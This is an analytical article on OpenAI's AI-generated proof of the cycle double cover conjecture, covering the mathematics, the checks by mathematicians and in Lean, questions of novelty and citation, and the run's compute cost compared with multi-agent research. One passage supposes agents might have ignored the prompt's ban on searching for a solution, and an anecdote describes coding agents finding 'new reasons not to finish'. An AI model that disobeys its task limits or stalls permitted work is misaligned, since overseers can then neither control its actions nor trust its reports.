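The construction uses one set of edges for each of the eight elements of F_2^3, so it covers the graph with at most eight even subgraphs. An even subgraph is a set of edges with an even number at every vertex, and it always splits into cycles. The bound extends from cubic graphs to all bridgeless graphs because shrinking a ring to a point leaves an even subgraph even.

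Each of the eight subgraphs may consist of many separate cycles, so the total number of cycles can exceed eight. Lai, Yu and Zhang proved in 1994 that if a cubic graph with *n* vertices, no parallel edges and no cutvertex has a cycle double cover, then it has one with at most *n*/2 cycles, unless it is the graph of the tetrahedron. Oum points out that this bound now holds unconditionally, because the new theorem shows that every such graph has a double cover.

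Eight subgraphs are probably more than necessary. Oum includes Jaeger's proof that a cubic graph has a double cover by three or four even subgraphs only if it is 3-edge-colourable. Zhang traces a related result to Tutte's 1948 paper, for covers by four subgraphs in which the two at each edge run in opposite directions. Snarks are not 3-edge-colourable, so they need at least five even subgraphs. Celmins and Preissmann conjectured in the 1980s that five are always enough. *A tris of perfect matchings in bridgeless claw-free cubic graphs* (2026) still listed that conjecture as open in September, two months after OpenAI's proof.

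Ulyanov proved that five subgraphs are enough for a double cover of any cubic graph with a cycle that touches every edge. Hušek and Šámal showed that every cover by eight labelled even subgraphs, some of them possibly empty, comes from exactly one flow and one solution of the equations. A cover by five is a cover by eight with three left empty, so OpenAI's construction can in principle produce every cover by five, given the right flow. Hušek and Šámal also worked out what that flow must satisfy. When all edges whose flow value begins with 1 are removed, each remaining piece of the graph must contain an even number of vertices that met an edge with the value 100 before the removal. Nobody has shown that every bridgeless cubic graph has such a flow.

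Another approach uses perfect matchings, which are sets of edges that meet every vertex exactly once. A cubic graph is claw-free if at least two of the three neighbours of each vertex are joined to each other. Hakobyan and Mkrtchyan proved in 2019 that the five-subgraph conjecture is true exactly when four perfect matchings can cover all the edges of every bridgeless claw-free cubic graph. *Covering Bridgeless Claw-Free Cubic Graphs with Perfect Matchings* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) proves that four perfect matchings can always cover at least 299/315 of the edges of such a graph, or about 95%.

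## How the proof was verified, and how much of it was new

### Who checked the proof

Graph theorists had reason to distrust another claimed proof. When Souza posted one in 2012, readers of Open Problem Garden, a website that collects unsolved problems, found that the Petersen graph seemed to contradict one of its theorems and that one of its lemmas had an unresolved issue.

Mathematicians have confirmed OpenAI's proof. The Decoder and Spencer both wrote in their first reports that this had yet to happen, but it took only weeks. Jim Geelen's notes on the proof are dated 20 July and Oum's exposition 4 August. In a guest post on the Matroid Union, a blog by specialists in a neighbouring part of combinatorics, Carmesin writes "yes, the proof is correct" and lists the ways people have checked it.

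Geelen and Oum each rebuilt the argument in different terms, so their expositions are better evidence that the proof is correct than a reader's approval would be. One of these rewrites would probably have exposed a mistake hidden in OpenAI's notation.

Radek Hušek and Robert Šámal derived the same equations a third way in *Exponentially Many Circuit Double Covers*, from drawings of graphs on surfaces. They found that the equations can fail once a flow has four coordinates. OpenAI's argument breaks down at the same point, which is reassuring too, because a faulty argument often seems to prove false statements as well.

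### What a Lean check settles

Carmesin counts three separate formalisations in Lean 4, the current version of the proof checker. OpenAI published one, Krystal Guo formalised the core argument, and Vaibhav Bajpai, Utku Okur and Carmesin wrote the third.

To formalise a proof, someone writes the definitions, the theorem and every step in Lean's language, and the program checks that each step follows from the earlier ones. The check would fail on a false theorem, such as the one readers suspected in Souza's paper. People still have to confirm that the theorem stated in the code is the conjecture. Spencer describes this as reducing the job from "check every step" to "check the fine print".

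The exact definitions matter most where a mistake would make the theorem easier to prove. If the code let a cycle run along an edge and straight back, the theorem would be trivial, and Lean would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. A mistake that makes the theorem harder to prove is harmless. For example, if the code required all the cycles in a cover to be different, a triangle would be a counterexample, so no proof could pass.

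The code can be compared with the careful statement of the conjecture in OpenAI's prompt. That statement allows parallel edges and disconnected graphs, gives a graph without edges the empty cover, and rules out extra assumptions such as cubicity or planarity. Some differences would hardly matter. For example, if the code proved the theorem only for graphs without parallel edges, you could still deduce the full theorem by putting a new vertex in the middle of every parallel edge, finding a cycle double cover of the new graph, and removing the extra vertices.

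A reader also has to check a formalisation for hidden assumptions. OpenAI's paper cites older work for the reduction to cubic graphs and the existence of the flow. A formalisation of the whole theorem has to prove both, but a formalisation of only the core argument can start from a cubic graph that already has a flow. Readers can see that starting point in the formal statement, and they can use Lean to list any axioms or unproved steps that the theorem depends on.

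For this conjecture, the definitions are easy to check. A graph, a bridge, a cycle and a double cover can each be defined in a few lines, and separate teams are unlikely to have made the same mistake in the definitions.

### New theorem, new step, new theory

A proof can be new because it establishes a theorem nobody had proved, contains a step nobody had published, or introduces a theory whose concepts and methods people can use elsewhere.

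The theorem is new. Earlier results covered only special classes of graph, and Souza and Clarke both withdrew their claims to have proved the general case. The proof also gives a slightly stronger result than the conjecture, since it covers the graph with at most eight even subgraphs.

The proof introduces no new theory, which is easy to check from the reference list in OpenAI's paper. It uses results from papers by Tutte (1954) and Jaeger (1976), Kilpatrick's 1975 thesis and Jaeger's 1985 survey, and the rest is undergraduate linear algebra. The only later references are Tutte's 1987 letter and the 1994 theorem on graphs with no Petersen subdivision, and the proof needs neither.

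It is harder to judge whether the proof contains a new step. That depends on how close graph theorists had already come to a proof, and they had come very close in 1983.

### The cover of 1983

That year Jean-Claude Bermond, Bill Jackson and François Jaeger published *Shortest coverings of graphs with cycles*, in which they wanted to cover every edge at least once with cycles of small total length. They also proved that every bridgeless graph has seven even subgraphs that together use every edge exactly four times. Oum gives the proof in a few lines, and it starts from the same F_2^3-flow as OpenAI's.

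For each nonzero triple *r*, let *C_r* be the set of edges *e* whose flow value satisfies *r* · *f*(*e*) = 1. The flow values at each vertex add up to 0, so an even number of the edges there belong to *C_r*. Each *C_r* is therefore an even subgraph, and the seven nonzero triples give seven such subgraphs.

An edge with the value 110 belongs to *C_r* when *r* is 100, 010, 101 or 011, so it is in four of the seven subgraphs. Edges with any other nonzero value are also in exactly four.

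In 1992 Genghua Fan used Seymour's stronger flow theorem to find ten even subgraphs that together use every edge exactly six times. Combining copies of these two kinds of cover lets you use every edge exactly *k* times for any even *k* of at least four. Odd *k* is impossible in a cubic graph, because even subgraphs use an even number of edge-ends in total at each vertex, but using each of a vertex's three edges *k* times takes 3*k* edge-ends, which is odd when *k* is odd. So for cubic graphs, *k* = 2 had been the only open case since 1992.

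The seven subgraphs of 1983 do not always contain a double cover. Suppose the flow uses all seven nonzero values. Each *C_r* contains the edges of exactly four of those values, so a list of *k* subgraphs contains 4*k* values, counting repeats. A double cover would need each of the seven values twice, for a total of 14, which is not a multiple of four.

### What the 2026 proof adds

In the 1983 construction, the flow value of an edge determines which subgraphs it belongs to, so two edges with the same value always belong to the same subgraphs. In OpenAI's proof, an edge with the value *x* still gets two labels that differ by *x*, but which of the four possible pairs it gets also depends on the shifts at its ends. Two edges with the same value can therefore belong to different subgraphs.

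This freedom means the two ends of each edge must be made to agree, a problem that doesn't arise in the 1983 construction. OpenAI's proof adds a system of equations for this problem and a parity argument that solves the system.

The old cover can be recovered from the new one. The new cover has eight subgraphs *M_s*, one for each element *s* of F_2^3. For a given *r*, adding the four with *r* · *s* = 1 and dropping any edge that occurs twice gives *C_r*. This works because an edge remains exactly when one of its two labels is among the four and the other is not, which is equivalent to *r* · *f*(*e*) = 1. OpenAI's proof therefore splits the 1983 subgraphs into finer pieces, and the missing idea was that the pieces could vary from place to place in the graph.

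Hušek and Šámal trace the technique to Tutte rather than to the 1983 paper, but they too regard the nonzero right-hand side of the equations as new. Their judgement carries some weight because they were already publishing on how many double covers a graph has before OpenAI's announcement. The proof contains a new step, about a page long, both by their account and by comparison with the 1983 paper.

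### Bloom's assessment and the missing citation

Thomas Bloom gave the fullest early assessment, calling it "a very nice proof" the day after the announcement. The Decoder quotes him as saying the proof was "short, elementary, and could have been discovered in the 1980s". The dates in OpenAI's reference list support his point about the 1980s.

To explain why nobody had found the proof, Bloom imagines a mathematician "trying the natural labelling first", checking the linear algebra, and giving up when it fails, having expected it to fail anyway. Bloom says the AI "does not get discouraged and keeps trying small variations".

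Bloom doesn't specify the natural labelling. It may be a fixed rule that assigns a pair of labels to each flow value, as the colours do in a 3-edge-colourable graph. If such a rule has to work for every combination of values that can meet at a vertex, each label must produce one of the 1983 subgraphs or nothing, and the count of 14 makes that impossible. Someone who got that far could easily have concluded that the flow didn't contain enough information for a double cover. But this is a guess about Bloom's explanation, which is itself a guess, and nobody has reported an attempt that stopped at that point.

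Andrew Sutherland gave Scientific American a less specific explanation, that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, so the reputation persists. That can't be the whole explanation here, because people worked on this problem for decades. Noga Alon of Princeton, who with Michael Tarsi posed a related conjecture about short cycle covers, told the magazine that the cycle double cover conjecture had received "a considerable amount of attention over the years" and that the proof was surprisingly short. Alon also called the result an impressive example of how AI tools are already changing mathematical research.

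Bloom praised the proof but criticized how OpenAI's paper treats earlier work. He traces the central ideas back at least to the 1983 paper, assumes that this earlier work was "a big influence" on the proof, and thinks it "a shame that it does not mention them at all". A reader who knew only OpenAI's paper might think the model had invented the whole strategy. Bloom says AI-generated papers often use strategies from the literature without proper citation.

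The complaint is fair, though the omission is narrower than it may sound. OpenAI credits Jaeger and Kilpatrick with the flow, Jaeger with the reduction to snarks, and Szekeres with the case of 3-edge-colourable graphs, and it refers readers to Jaeger's survey for background. It doesn't mention that people had already used this flow to build covers by even subgraphs. Specialists left this out too. Geelen cites only Jaeger's flow theorem and OpenAI's paper, and Hušek and Šámal go back to Tutte without mentioning the 1983 work. But Geelen was writing notes on someone else's proof, and whoever announces a theorem has a greater duty to explain where its ideas come from. A journal referee would probably have asked for the citation.

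OpenAI does not appear to have replied in public.

### Retrieval, recombination or discovery

Bloom also doubts that the model came up with the solution unaided, because it usually starts by finding and reading all the related papers. This doubt could mean several things, and the evidence for them differs a lot.

The model is very unlikely to have retrieved a finished proof from its training data or the web, because one probably didn't exist. A two-page proof of one of the best-known conjectures in graph theory would have been hard to overlook, and none of the specialists who wrote about the result has pointed to one. Zhang, who wrote a note specifically to correct the history of the problem, describes Tutte's early theorems but no earlier proof. Bloom, who was looking for missing credit, named a precursor but no earlier version of the proof itself. The prompt also forbade searching for a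 solution, although nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the agents obeyed.

The model certainly recombined published ideas, and OpenAI's paper acknowledges this when it lists the reduction, the flow and the comparison with 3-edge-colourings. It is less clear how, if at all, the model used the 1983 construction. An agent may have found the 1983 paper during the run, since the prompt allowed searches for background, or the model may have learned the construction in training. It could also have gone straight from the flow to pairs of labels without using the seven subgraphs, which the published proof neither mentions nor needs.

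The prompt doesn't contain the remaining step, from flow to pairs. It lists flow formulations and algebraic viewpoints among its approaches but includes nothing about pairs of labels, shifts or a system of equations. Nobody has produced an earlier text with those equations and their nonzero right-hand side. The best explanation is that the model found the step during the run, unless OpenAI supplied help that it hasn't disclosed.

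The Decoder interprets Bloom as leaning towards the view that the proof recombines existing ideas. But in his own account, the proof depends on a small twist that people had missed, and the model couldn't have taken that twist from the literature if it wasn't there. Both descriptions can be right, since the strategy could have come from the literature and the decisive page from the model.

### What followed

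Hušek and Šámal used OpenAI's equations to count covers. They proved that if a connected bridgeless cubic graph with *n* vertices is 3-edge-colourable, it has at least 2^(*n*/2 − 1) cycle double covers. The graph of a tetrahedron has four vertices, so the bound is two. It has exactly two cycle double covers, one made up of the four triangles and the other of the three cycles through all the vertices.

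They also proved that the number grows exponentially for cubic graphs that have no cycle shorter than 16 edges and that you can't disconnect by removing fewer than three edges. The number 16 comes from a close race between two exponentials:

- Such a graph has at least 2^(*n*/2 − 1) flows, by a theorem of DeVos, Langhede, Mohar and Šámal. Each flow gives at least one cover by eight labelled subgraphs, and different flows give different covers.
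- Several labelled covers can split into the same list of cycles. For a list of *c* cycles, at most about 6^*c* labelled covers do so.
- The cycles in a double cover have a total length of 3*n*, so if each has at least 16 edges, *c* is at most 3*n*/16. Then 6^*c* is at most about 2^(0.485*n*), slightly less than 2^(*n*/2).

If cycles of length 15 were allowed, the second exponential would be larger and the argument would fail. Hušek and Šámal earlier conjectured that the bound 2^(*n*/2 − 1) holds for every connected bridgeless cubic graph, which remains unproved.

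The proof also settled some older conjectures without any further work. Adrian Bondy's conjectured bound of *n*/2 cycles for cubic graphs needed only a proof that a double cover exists. Another conjecture, listed as open on Open Problem Garden, is that there is a list of cycles, each with a direction, that together run along every edge exactly twice in each direction. Listing every cycle of a double cover once in each direction gives such a list.

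The theorem also extends beyond graphs to certain lists of vectors of 0s and 1s, where a cycle is a set of vectors that add up to 0 modulo 2. A graph is the special case in which each edge is a vector with 1s in the places of its two ends. Ury Jamshy and Michael Tarsi had proved that the conjecture for graphs implies the same statement for all lists that avoid one seven-vector pattern and in which every vector lies on some cycle. Oum now states the result for these lists as a theorem. The bound of eight does not carry over, because no fixed number of cycles is enough for all of them.

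### What the proof leaves open

Bondy also conjectured that every bridgeless graph with *n* vertices and no loops or parallel edges has a double cover with at most *n* − 1 cycles. This would be the best possible bound, because if every two vertices are joined, each vertex meets *n* − 1 edges, and a double cover needs *n* − 1 different cycles through that vertex. According to Oum, this conjecture doesn't follow immediately from the new method.

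The five-cycle conjecture, that five even subgraphs are always enough, is also open. Daniel Archdeacon and Jaeger proposed an orientable version, in which each cycle in the five subgraphs has a direction and the two cycles through any edge run along it in opposite directions. It would imply Tutte's 5-flow conjecture, one of the main open problems about flows. To see why, we can number the subgraphs from 1 to 5 and give each edge the number of the subgraph that runs forwards along it minus the number of the one that runs backwards. These differences balance at every vertex, and none is 0 modulo 5.

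OpenAI's proof does little to help orient the cycles in a double cover. Adding and subtracting are the same in F_2^3, so the labels don't record which way a cycle runs. In Oum's exposition, it is still a conjecture that every bridgeless graph has an orientable double cover, even without a limit of five subgraphs. Tutte's early theorems, which Zhang restates in modern terms, settle only the smallest cases for cubic graphs. Three directed subgraphs are enough exactly when the graph is bipartite (its vertices split into two groups with every edge running between them), and four are enough exactly when it is 3-edge-colourable.

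The strong embedding conjecture remains open for graphs with vertices where four or more edges meet. At a vertex of a cubic graph, the three surrounding discs always form a single patch of surface. At a vertex with four edges, the discs may form two separate patches that touch only at that point, and OpenAI's construction doesn't prevent this when the rings of new vertices shrink back to points.

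A stronger version of the 1983 theorem also remains unproven. Claude Berge and D. R. Fulkerson conjectured that every bridgeless cubic graph has six perfect matchings that together contain each edge exactly twice. The edges outside a perfect matching form an even subgraph, so the conjecture is equivalent to finding six even subgraphs that together contain each edge exactly four times. Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger proved that seven are enough, and Oum still listed the case of six as a conjecture in August.

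## What "under an hour" measures

The time of under an hour that OpenAI reported is wall-clock time, the time from the start of a run to its end. It is a much poorer measure of how much computation the proof took, because up to 64 agents could work at once, and an hour in which all 64 worked would still count as one hour.

### Four quantities

Three other quantities better reflect the amount of computation. Total agent time is the sum of the time each agent spent working. The token count covers all the text the agents wrote, including reasoning that nobody outside OpenAI has seen. The price is what a customer would have paid for the same run.

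Wall-clock time, total agent time, token use and cost can change separately. Suppose one agent takes ten hours to try ten ideas, and ten agents try the same ideas in one hour. Wall-clock time falls, but total agent time stays at ten hours. Token use and cost probably rise a little, since each agent has to read the problem and report back. Faster hardware would shorten both times without changing token use, while a price cut would change only the cost.

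OpenAI has published only the wall-clock time for this run, but we can still put an upper limit on the total agent time. With at most 64 subagents active for under an hour, the subagents worked for less than 64 hours in total, and the root added up to one more. The total could be far lower. If the root started twenty subagents and each worked for fifteen minutes, their total would be five hours.

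OpenAI hasn't said how it timed the run. For the multi-agent benchmark results in its release post, it measured the root agent's time and counted the tokens and cost of all agents. If Ethan Knight's figure was measured the same way, it would cover the time from when the root agent received the prompt to when it returned its answer, including any adversarial audit.

### What the run might have cost

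At launch, GPT-5.6 Sol cost $30 per million output tokens. Suppose that each agent writes 50 tokens a second and that 64 agents write without pause for an hour. They produce

64 × 3,600 × 50 ≈ 11.5 million tokens,

which cost about $346. This is an illustration, not an estimate of the actual bill, and the speed in it is just a round number.

Better speed figures are available, though none dates from the week of the run. In August, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, or up to 14 times the standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, listed measured speeds for Sol at the max setting of 102 tokens a second in late October (*GPT-5.6 Sol (Max) vs. Grok 4.5 (High)*) and 113 in late November (*GPT-5.6 Sol*). By then newer models had replaced Sol, so it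 may have had less traffic and run faster than in July.

| Tokens per second | Basis | Tokens from 64 agents in an hour | Output cost at the launch price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Round number | 11.5 million | $346 |
| 54 | Implied by OpenAI's Ultrafast figures | 12.3 million | $370 |
| 113 | Measured in November 2026 | 26.0 million | $781 |

OpenAI may also have used a faster service than customers could buy. A footnote to the release post mentions an internal "alpha API" that outputs responses faster than the public one. The choice of hardware greatly affects the headline time. At Ultrafast's top speed, a run that spent an hour generating text at the standard speed would produce the same tokens and the same proof in under five minutes.

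The table leaves out the cost of input. An agent's context goes back through the model after each tool result, and OpenAI charged $5 per million input tokens at launch, with 90% off for text it had already stored. Input can easily be the larger part of the bill. In *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost*, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Sol at max used about 15,000 output tokens per task on its main index and cost $1.04 per task, of which output accounts for only about $0.45. If the run on the conjecture had the same proportions, it would have cost about $800 at the assumed speed and $1,800 at the measured one. These figures may be too high, because an agent that mostly reasons about graph theory probably uses less input per output token. They also assume that no agent sat idle.

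So a few hundred to a couple of thousand dollars seems plausible. The guess on Hacker News was roughly the same, and Willison reports a similar figure, under $2,000 per problem, for OpenAI's ten proofs in August. These amounts don't measure computation, because the price of the same tokens can change. OpenAI later cut the output price to $20 in a promotion, according to its model page for GPT-5.6 Sol, which would reduce the $781 in the table to $521. The prices also don't show what the computation cost OpenAI.

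### Why 64 agents are not 64 times faster

Suppose that a job takes one agent one unit of time and that a fraction *q* of it can be shared among *N* agents. The shared part then takes *q*/*N*, and the rest still takes 1 − *q*. The speed-up is therefore

1 / ((1 − *q*) + *q*/*N*).

By Amdahl's law, 64 agents are about 8.8 times as fast as one if 90% of the work can be split among them, but only about twice as fast if half can.

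| Share of the work that agents can divide | 4 agents | 16 agents | 64 agents | Limit with any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 3.1 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 99% | 3.9 | 13.9 | 39.3 | 100 |

In a run like OpenAI's, the work that can't be divided among agents would include the root agent reading the problem, making decisions between rounds and assembling the final proof. If 90% of the work could be divided, one agent would have needed nearly nine hours to do what 64 did in one hour. If only half could be, one agent would have needed about two hours, and most of the other 63 would have saved little time.

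The formula assumes a fixed amount of work, but a search for a proof can stop as soon as one agent has the right idea. Suppose an agent working alone is equally likely to find the key step at any moment and takes 32 hours on average. If 64 agents search independently, the first success comes after half an hour on average. With 20 minutes added in both cases for setting up and checking, the team needs an average of 50 minutes and the single agent 32 hours and 20 minutes, a speed-up of about 39 times. But if the agents bunch together on four lines of work, as in the earlier calculation about independence, the search alone takes eight hours on average.

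Under the same model, a single running time is weak evidence of the average. If the team's search takes five hours on average, about 18% of searches would still finish within the first hour. Someone who saw only one of those runs would think the method at least five times faster than it is.

Neither calculation accounts for coordination overhead. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, a 2026 study of software-building agents, tokens per agent fell as the first few agents were added, levelled off, and then rose, while total tokens kept growing. Dubach (2026), in *Finding the Performance–Cost–Speed Sweet Spot With LLMs*, describes Ultra agents in Codex that "expanded the plan, checked each other's work, and found new reasons not to finish". This is one user's anecdote about coding, but the same could happen under a prompt that tells agents to keep launching rounds and challenging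 each other.

### Ultra's gains with four agents

OpenAI's release post compares one GPT-5.6 Sol agent with Ultra's default of four on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Task | Sol | Ultra, four agents | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Complex command-line work | 88.8% | 91.9% | 28% |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts on the web | 90.4% | 92.2% | 19% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | Demonstrating security flaws in software | 71.2% | 74.3% | 11% |

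The gains are modest but appear real, and where the score was already around 90%, there was little room to improve. None of the three benchmarks tests research mathematics. The same post gives Sol's scores on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems (89% on the first three tiers and 83% on the fourth), but no Ultra score for comparison.

OpenAI acknowledges that Ultra also uses more tokens, so we can't tell from the comparison whether the improvement comes from using four agents instead of one or from using more tokens. A single agent with the same token allowance might have done just as well. OpenAI also simulated the times in the charts offline at its fast API speed but calculated the costs at regular prices, so a customer couldn't necessarily get that speed at that price.

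### One agent against several on the same budget

Several research groups have tried to separate the two explanations by giving a single agent and a team the same budget. The largest of these studies, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), compared a single agent with four kinds of team across 260 configurations, using nine models and six benchmarks. The agents in a team worked separately, under an orchestrator, by debating one another, or with both an orchestrator and debate.

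On average, teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent, but results varied widely between tasks. On financial analysis, a team under an orchestrator raised the mean score by 80.8%, from 0.349 to 0.631, because agents could study company filings, news and operations separately. On planning in Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

One of their Minecraft examples shows why. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that all the agents could already see, and a third to do the crafting. Only the third agent's work was necessary. Each step in such a task depends on the one before, so the agents can divide little of the work, and their messages to each other use up budget that a single agent would spend on the task.

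Kim and colleagues gave the teams and the single agent the same maximum number of reasoning rounds. But they report that the teams used 58% to 515% more tokens, so it is hard to tell how equal the budgets were, and any advantage was with the teams.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) controlled token use more directly. It compared one agent with five team designs on questions that require several linked facts, capping total thinking tokens at six levels from 100 to 10,000. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% correct, against 38.8% for the best team design, in which two agents debate. With 10,000 tokens, the gap narrowed to 42.6% against 42.3% for the best team. The teams had a clear lead only at 100 tokens, which is too few for much reasoning.

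*PACE* (2026), a later review, reports a mean difference of −0.007 over 96 comparisons at matched thinking tokens. This is almost certainly Tran and Kiela's data and not a second result, because their tables contain exactly 96 comparisons for two of their team designs, and those average −0.007. If the comparisons at the 100-token budget are left out, the teams trail by about 2.4 percentage points. Other results in *PACE* are more favorable to teams. At comparable computation, debate beat a simple majority vote by 1.3 points, and a design that merges several agents' answers beat it by 2.7.

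Other comparisons are less favorable to multi-agent systems. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), one agent with a larger token allowance scored 66.7% on a set of hard general-knowledge questions using 619 tokens, while a debate scored 60.7% using 17,401. The single agent's prompt was also worded differently, so the token allowance wasn't the only change. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026) examined 14 automatically generated team designs. Seven amounted to majority voting with more complicated labels, and four of those did worse than plain majority voting.

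Customer service seems to be a particularly bad fit for agent teams. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, simulated about 7,950 conversations and gave all the agents in a team one shared token budget. The teams scored 28 percentage points lower on average than a single agent. Without the token limit, a team at best matched the single agent and used 5.5 times as many tokens. Some of the deficit came from how the team was built. Yang and Shi report that the orchestrator planned without seeing the tool descriptions, and that another agent failed to follow about three quarters of its instructions to change data exactly as written.

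### Whether these results apply to a proof search

Tran and Kiela offer a theoretical reason for a single agent's advantage. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything in a single agent's context, and *M* the messages that a team passes along instead. If *M* is computed from *C*, then

*I*(*Y*; *M*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *C*),

where *I* measures how much information one quantity carries about the other. A summary can lose information about the answer, but it can't add any. An ideal agent that sees everything can therefore always do at least as well as one that sees only the messages.

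This argument works well for questions whose answers are scattered through documents, but it has little force for an open conjecture. The definition of a graph and the statement of the problem already determine whether the conjecture is true, so the first page of the prompt contains all the information needed to settle it. The agents still need computation to find a proof, and the inequality doesn't limit how much.

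The argument also assumes that an agent makes perfect use of its context. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the tokens in the context with random ones, the team did better than the single agent. A single agent attempting OpenAI's run would face a milder version of this problem. Writing 11.5 million tokens at 50 a second would take it 64 hours and fill Sol's context window of 1.05 million tokens about eleven times, so the software would have to compress its earlier work repeatedly. Separate contexts are most useful in this situation, and experiments capped at 10,000 tokens are far too short to reproduce it.

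Their analysis of individual questions supports the same conclusion. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the models, there were 124 questions that only the single agent got right and 72 that only the team got right. In those 72 cases, the team had considered about twice as many people, places and other entities, and the right answer appeared in its reasoning much more often. In the 124 cases, the team had usually wandered off the question. Wandering is unhelpful when the task is to name a film director, but some of it is necessary when searching for an idea that mathematicians had missed for decades.

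The models also differ. Kim and colleagues found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent scored above about 45%, although Yang and Shi point out that this pattern is not statistically significant after one of the original study's own corrections. Sol scored well above 45% on all three of OpenAI's benchmarks, and Ultra still scored higher. The extra tokens may explain the improvement, but OpenAI also says it trained GPT-5.6 for multi-agent work, whereas the controlled studies mostly put general-purpose models into teams that researchers had designed.

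A proof search probably falls between the financial analysis and the Minecraft planning, because its approaches can be tried separately but the steps of each argument have to be worked out in order. Running Sol many times with 64 agents, and many times with one agent and the same number of tokens, then counting the proofs from each setup would settle the matter for this problem. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published such an experiment.

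### Work outside the hour

The largest omission from the hour is training. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes training on a broad range of data from the internet, partners, users and paid trainers, followed by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards to try different strategies and recognise its mistakes. OpenAI's account of that training gives no figure for the computation used. Attributing all of it to one proof would be unfair, because the same model also writes code and answers email for many other people.

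"Under an hour" also excludes the time somebody spent choosing the problem and writing the prompt. The definitions and audit list in OpenAI's two-page prompt must have taken some time to work out, whether a person or a model wrote them.

Any earlier attempts could raise the totals by any amount. If OpenAI needed 100 runs of this size to get one proof, the output alone would cost about $78,000 at the measured speed and launch price, but the successful run would still have taken just under an hour. With enough hardware, OpenAI could have made all 100 attempts in that same hour.

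Then came the write-up with Codex, the Lean code and the weeks in which mathematicians checked and rewrote the proof.

The Decoder, like almost all the coverage, mentioned the hour alongside the problem's 50-year history. Both figures are elapsed time, and nobody has added up the hours mathematicians spent on the conjecture over those 50 years. Some of that work produced the flow theorem and the reduction to cubic graphs, which the agents could use without having to prove them.

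## Does the result show that more compute solves research problems?

OpenAI proved the cycle double cover conjecture with a general model rather than a system built for the problem. The prompt did not contain the key mathematical idea, and the model produced a proof within an hour. Graph theorists had known the flow theorem and the linear algebra since the 1970s, but they lacked someone to try enough variations, which anyone can now pay a model to do. If specialists failed for fifty years only because nobody tried the right variation, then computation at answering time can replace much research effort, and more of it should solve harder problems.

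This is a serious argument, but it could fail for several reasons. The model's training or the prompt's instructions to keep trying may have mattered more than the 64 agents. The conjecture may have been much easier than its reputation suggested. OpenAI may have tried many problems and announced only the one that worked. Extra computation may also stop helping long before it can solve the problems people care about most.

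### Whether it took 64 agents

Nobody appears to have published a controlled rerun with one agent, a smaller budget or a plainer prompt. *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) came closest. It tested seven models, most newer than GPT-5.6 Sol, on 40 problems that people or AI systems had solved in 2026, including this conjecture. Each agent had up to three hours per problem and had to submit its proof in Lean. Without web access, the best agent, running GPT-6.1 Sol, solved seven of the 40.

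Yao and colleagues don't list results problem by problem, but they report that, without live web access, the agents solved only one of the 21 problems rated most important, a question about free groups. The cycle double cover conjecture is probably among the other 20. If so, every model failed to reprove it, which would be some evidence that 64 agents can do in an hour what a smaller effort can't do in three hours. But an agent that found the two-page argument would still have had to prove in Lean any older theorems that OpenAI's paper cites and Lean's library lacked.

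Small compute budgets have produced strong results on other problems. In *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro*, Huang (2026) tested an older model on the conjecture that a finite set of real numbers must have nearly as many different sums, or nearly as many different products, as its size allows. Mathematicians refuted the conjecture only after the model's release, so the model couldn't have learned the answer in training, and Huang turned off web search. The program sent three prompts in a row, asking for a plan, a proof and a critical review. Seven of eight independent trials produced a correct disproof, and in the eighth the model pointed out the gap in its own argument.

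Huang's trials used about 132,000 reasoning tokens on average. That is just over 1% of the 11.5 million that 64 agents would write in an hour at 50 tokens a second. The failed trial used the most, about 182,000, because the model started with a bad plan and kept trying to repair it.

The comparison isn't perfect. Huang told the model that the conjecture was false and that someone had recently proved this, which is more help than OpenAI's instruction to assume a proof exists. "One agent" may also be misleading. Scientific American, in an article on the second batch of First Proof problems, describes ChatGPT-5.5 Pro as several models combined in an opaque framework, so it may do some work in parallel internally. The same may be true of GPT-5.6 Pro, which Ulyanov used to prove Sabidussi's conjecture.

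Two teams also created an accidental comparison using Sol Ultra itself when they gave it the same open question in July. The question was about unclonable encryption, a way of encrypting a message in a quantum state so that nobody can split it into two copies that both reveal the message once the key is known. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* reports that Seyoon Ragavan, an MIT graduate student who had tried the problem without success a couple of years earlier, ran Sol Ultra in two-hour stretches, checking its progress after each one and redirecting it when necessary. Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai used a UCLA system that helps models pursue and criticise possible solutions. The two teams submitted their papers three hours and 18 minutes apart.

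Two quite different ways of organising the work led to the same result within days, which suggests that the arrangement mattered less than the model and the problem being ready to solve. This doesn't show that one agent would have been enough, since Ultra runs four agents by default and people guided or refined the work in both cases.

*Frame Properties of Effective Stationary Sequences* (2026) used OpenAI's prompt as a template but asked for five or six subagents instead of 64. It describes the AI-generated proofs as remarkably intricate for "consumer-grade" resources, and suggests that explicitly asking for subagents is becoming obsolete as models improve. It doesn't report trying the same problems with 64 agents or with one.

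*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, reports an ablation (a test that removes one part of a system to see whether results change) on a benchmark of conjectures about integer sequences. An agent that could delegate to subagents did no better than a basic agent with minimal tools. In the second batch of First Proof, by contrast, the same ChatGPT model did better inside a system that let it consult Claude and Gemini when it was stuck. That system added both different models and more computation, so either could explain the improvement.

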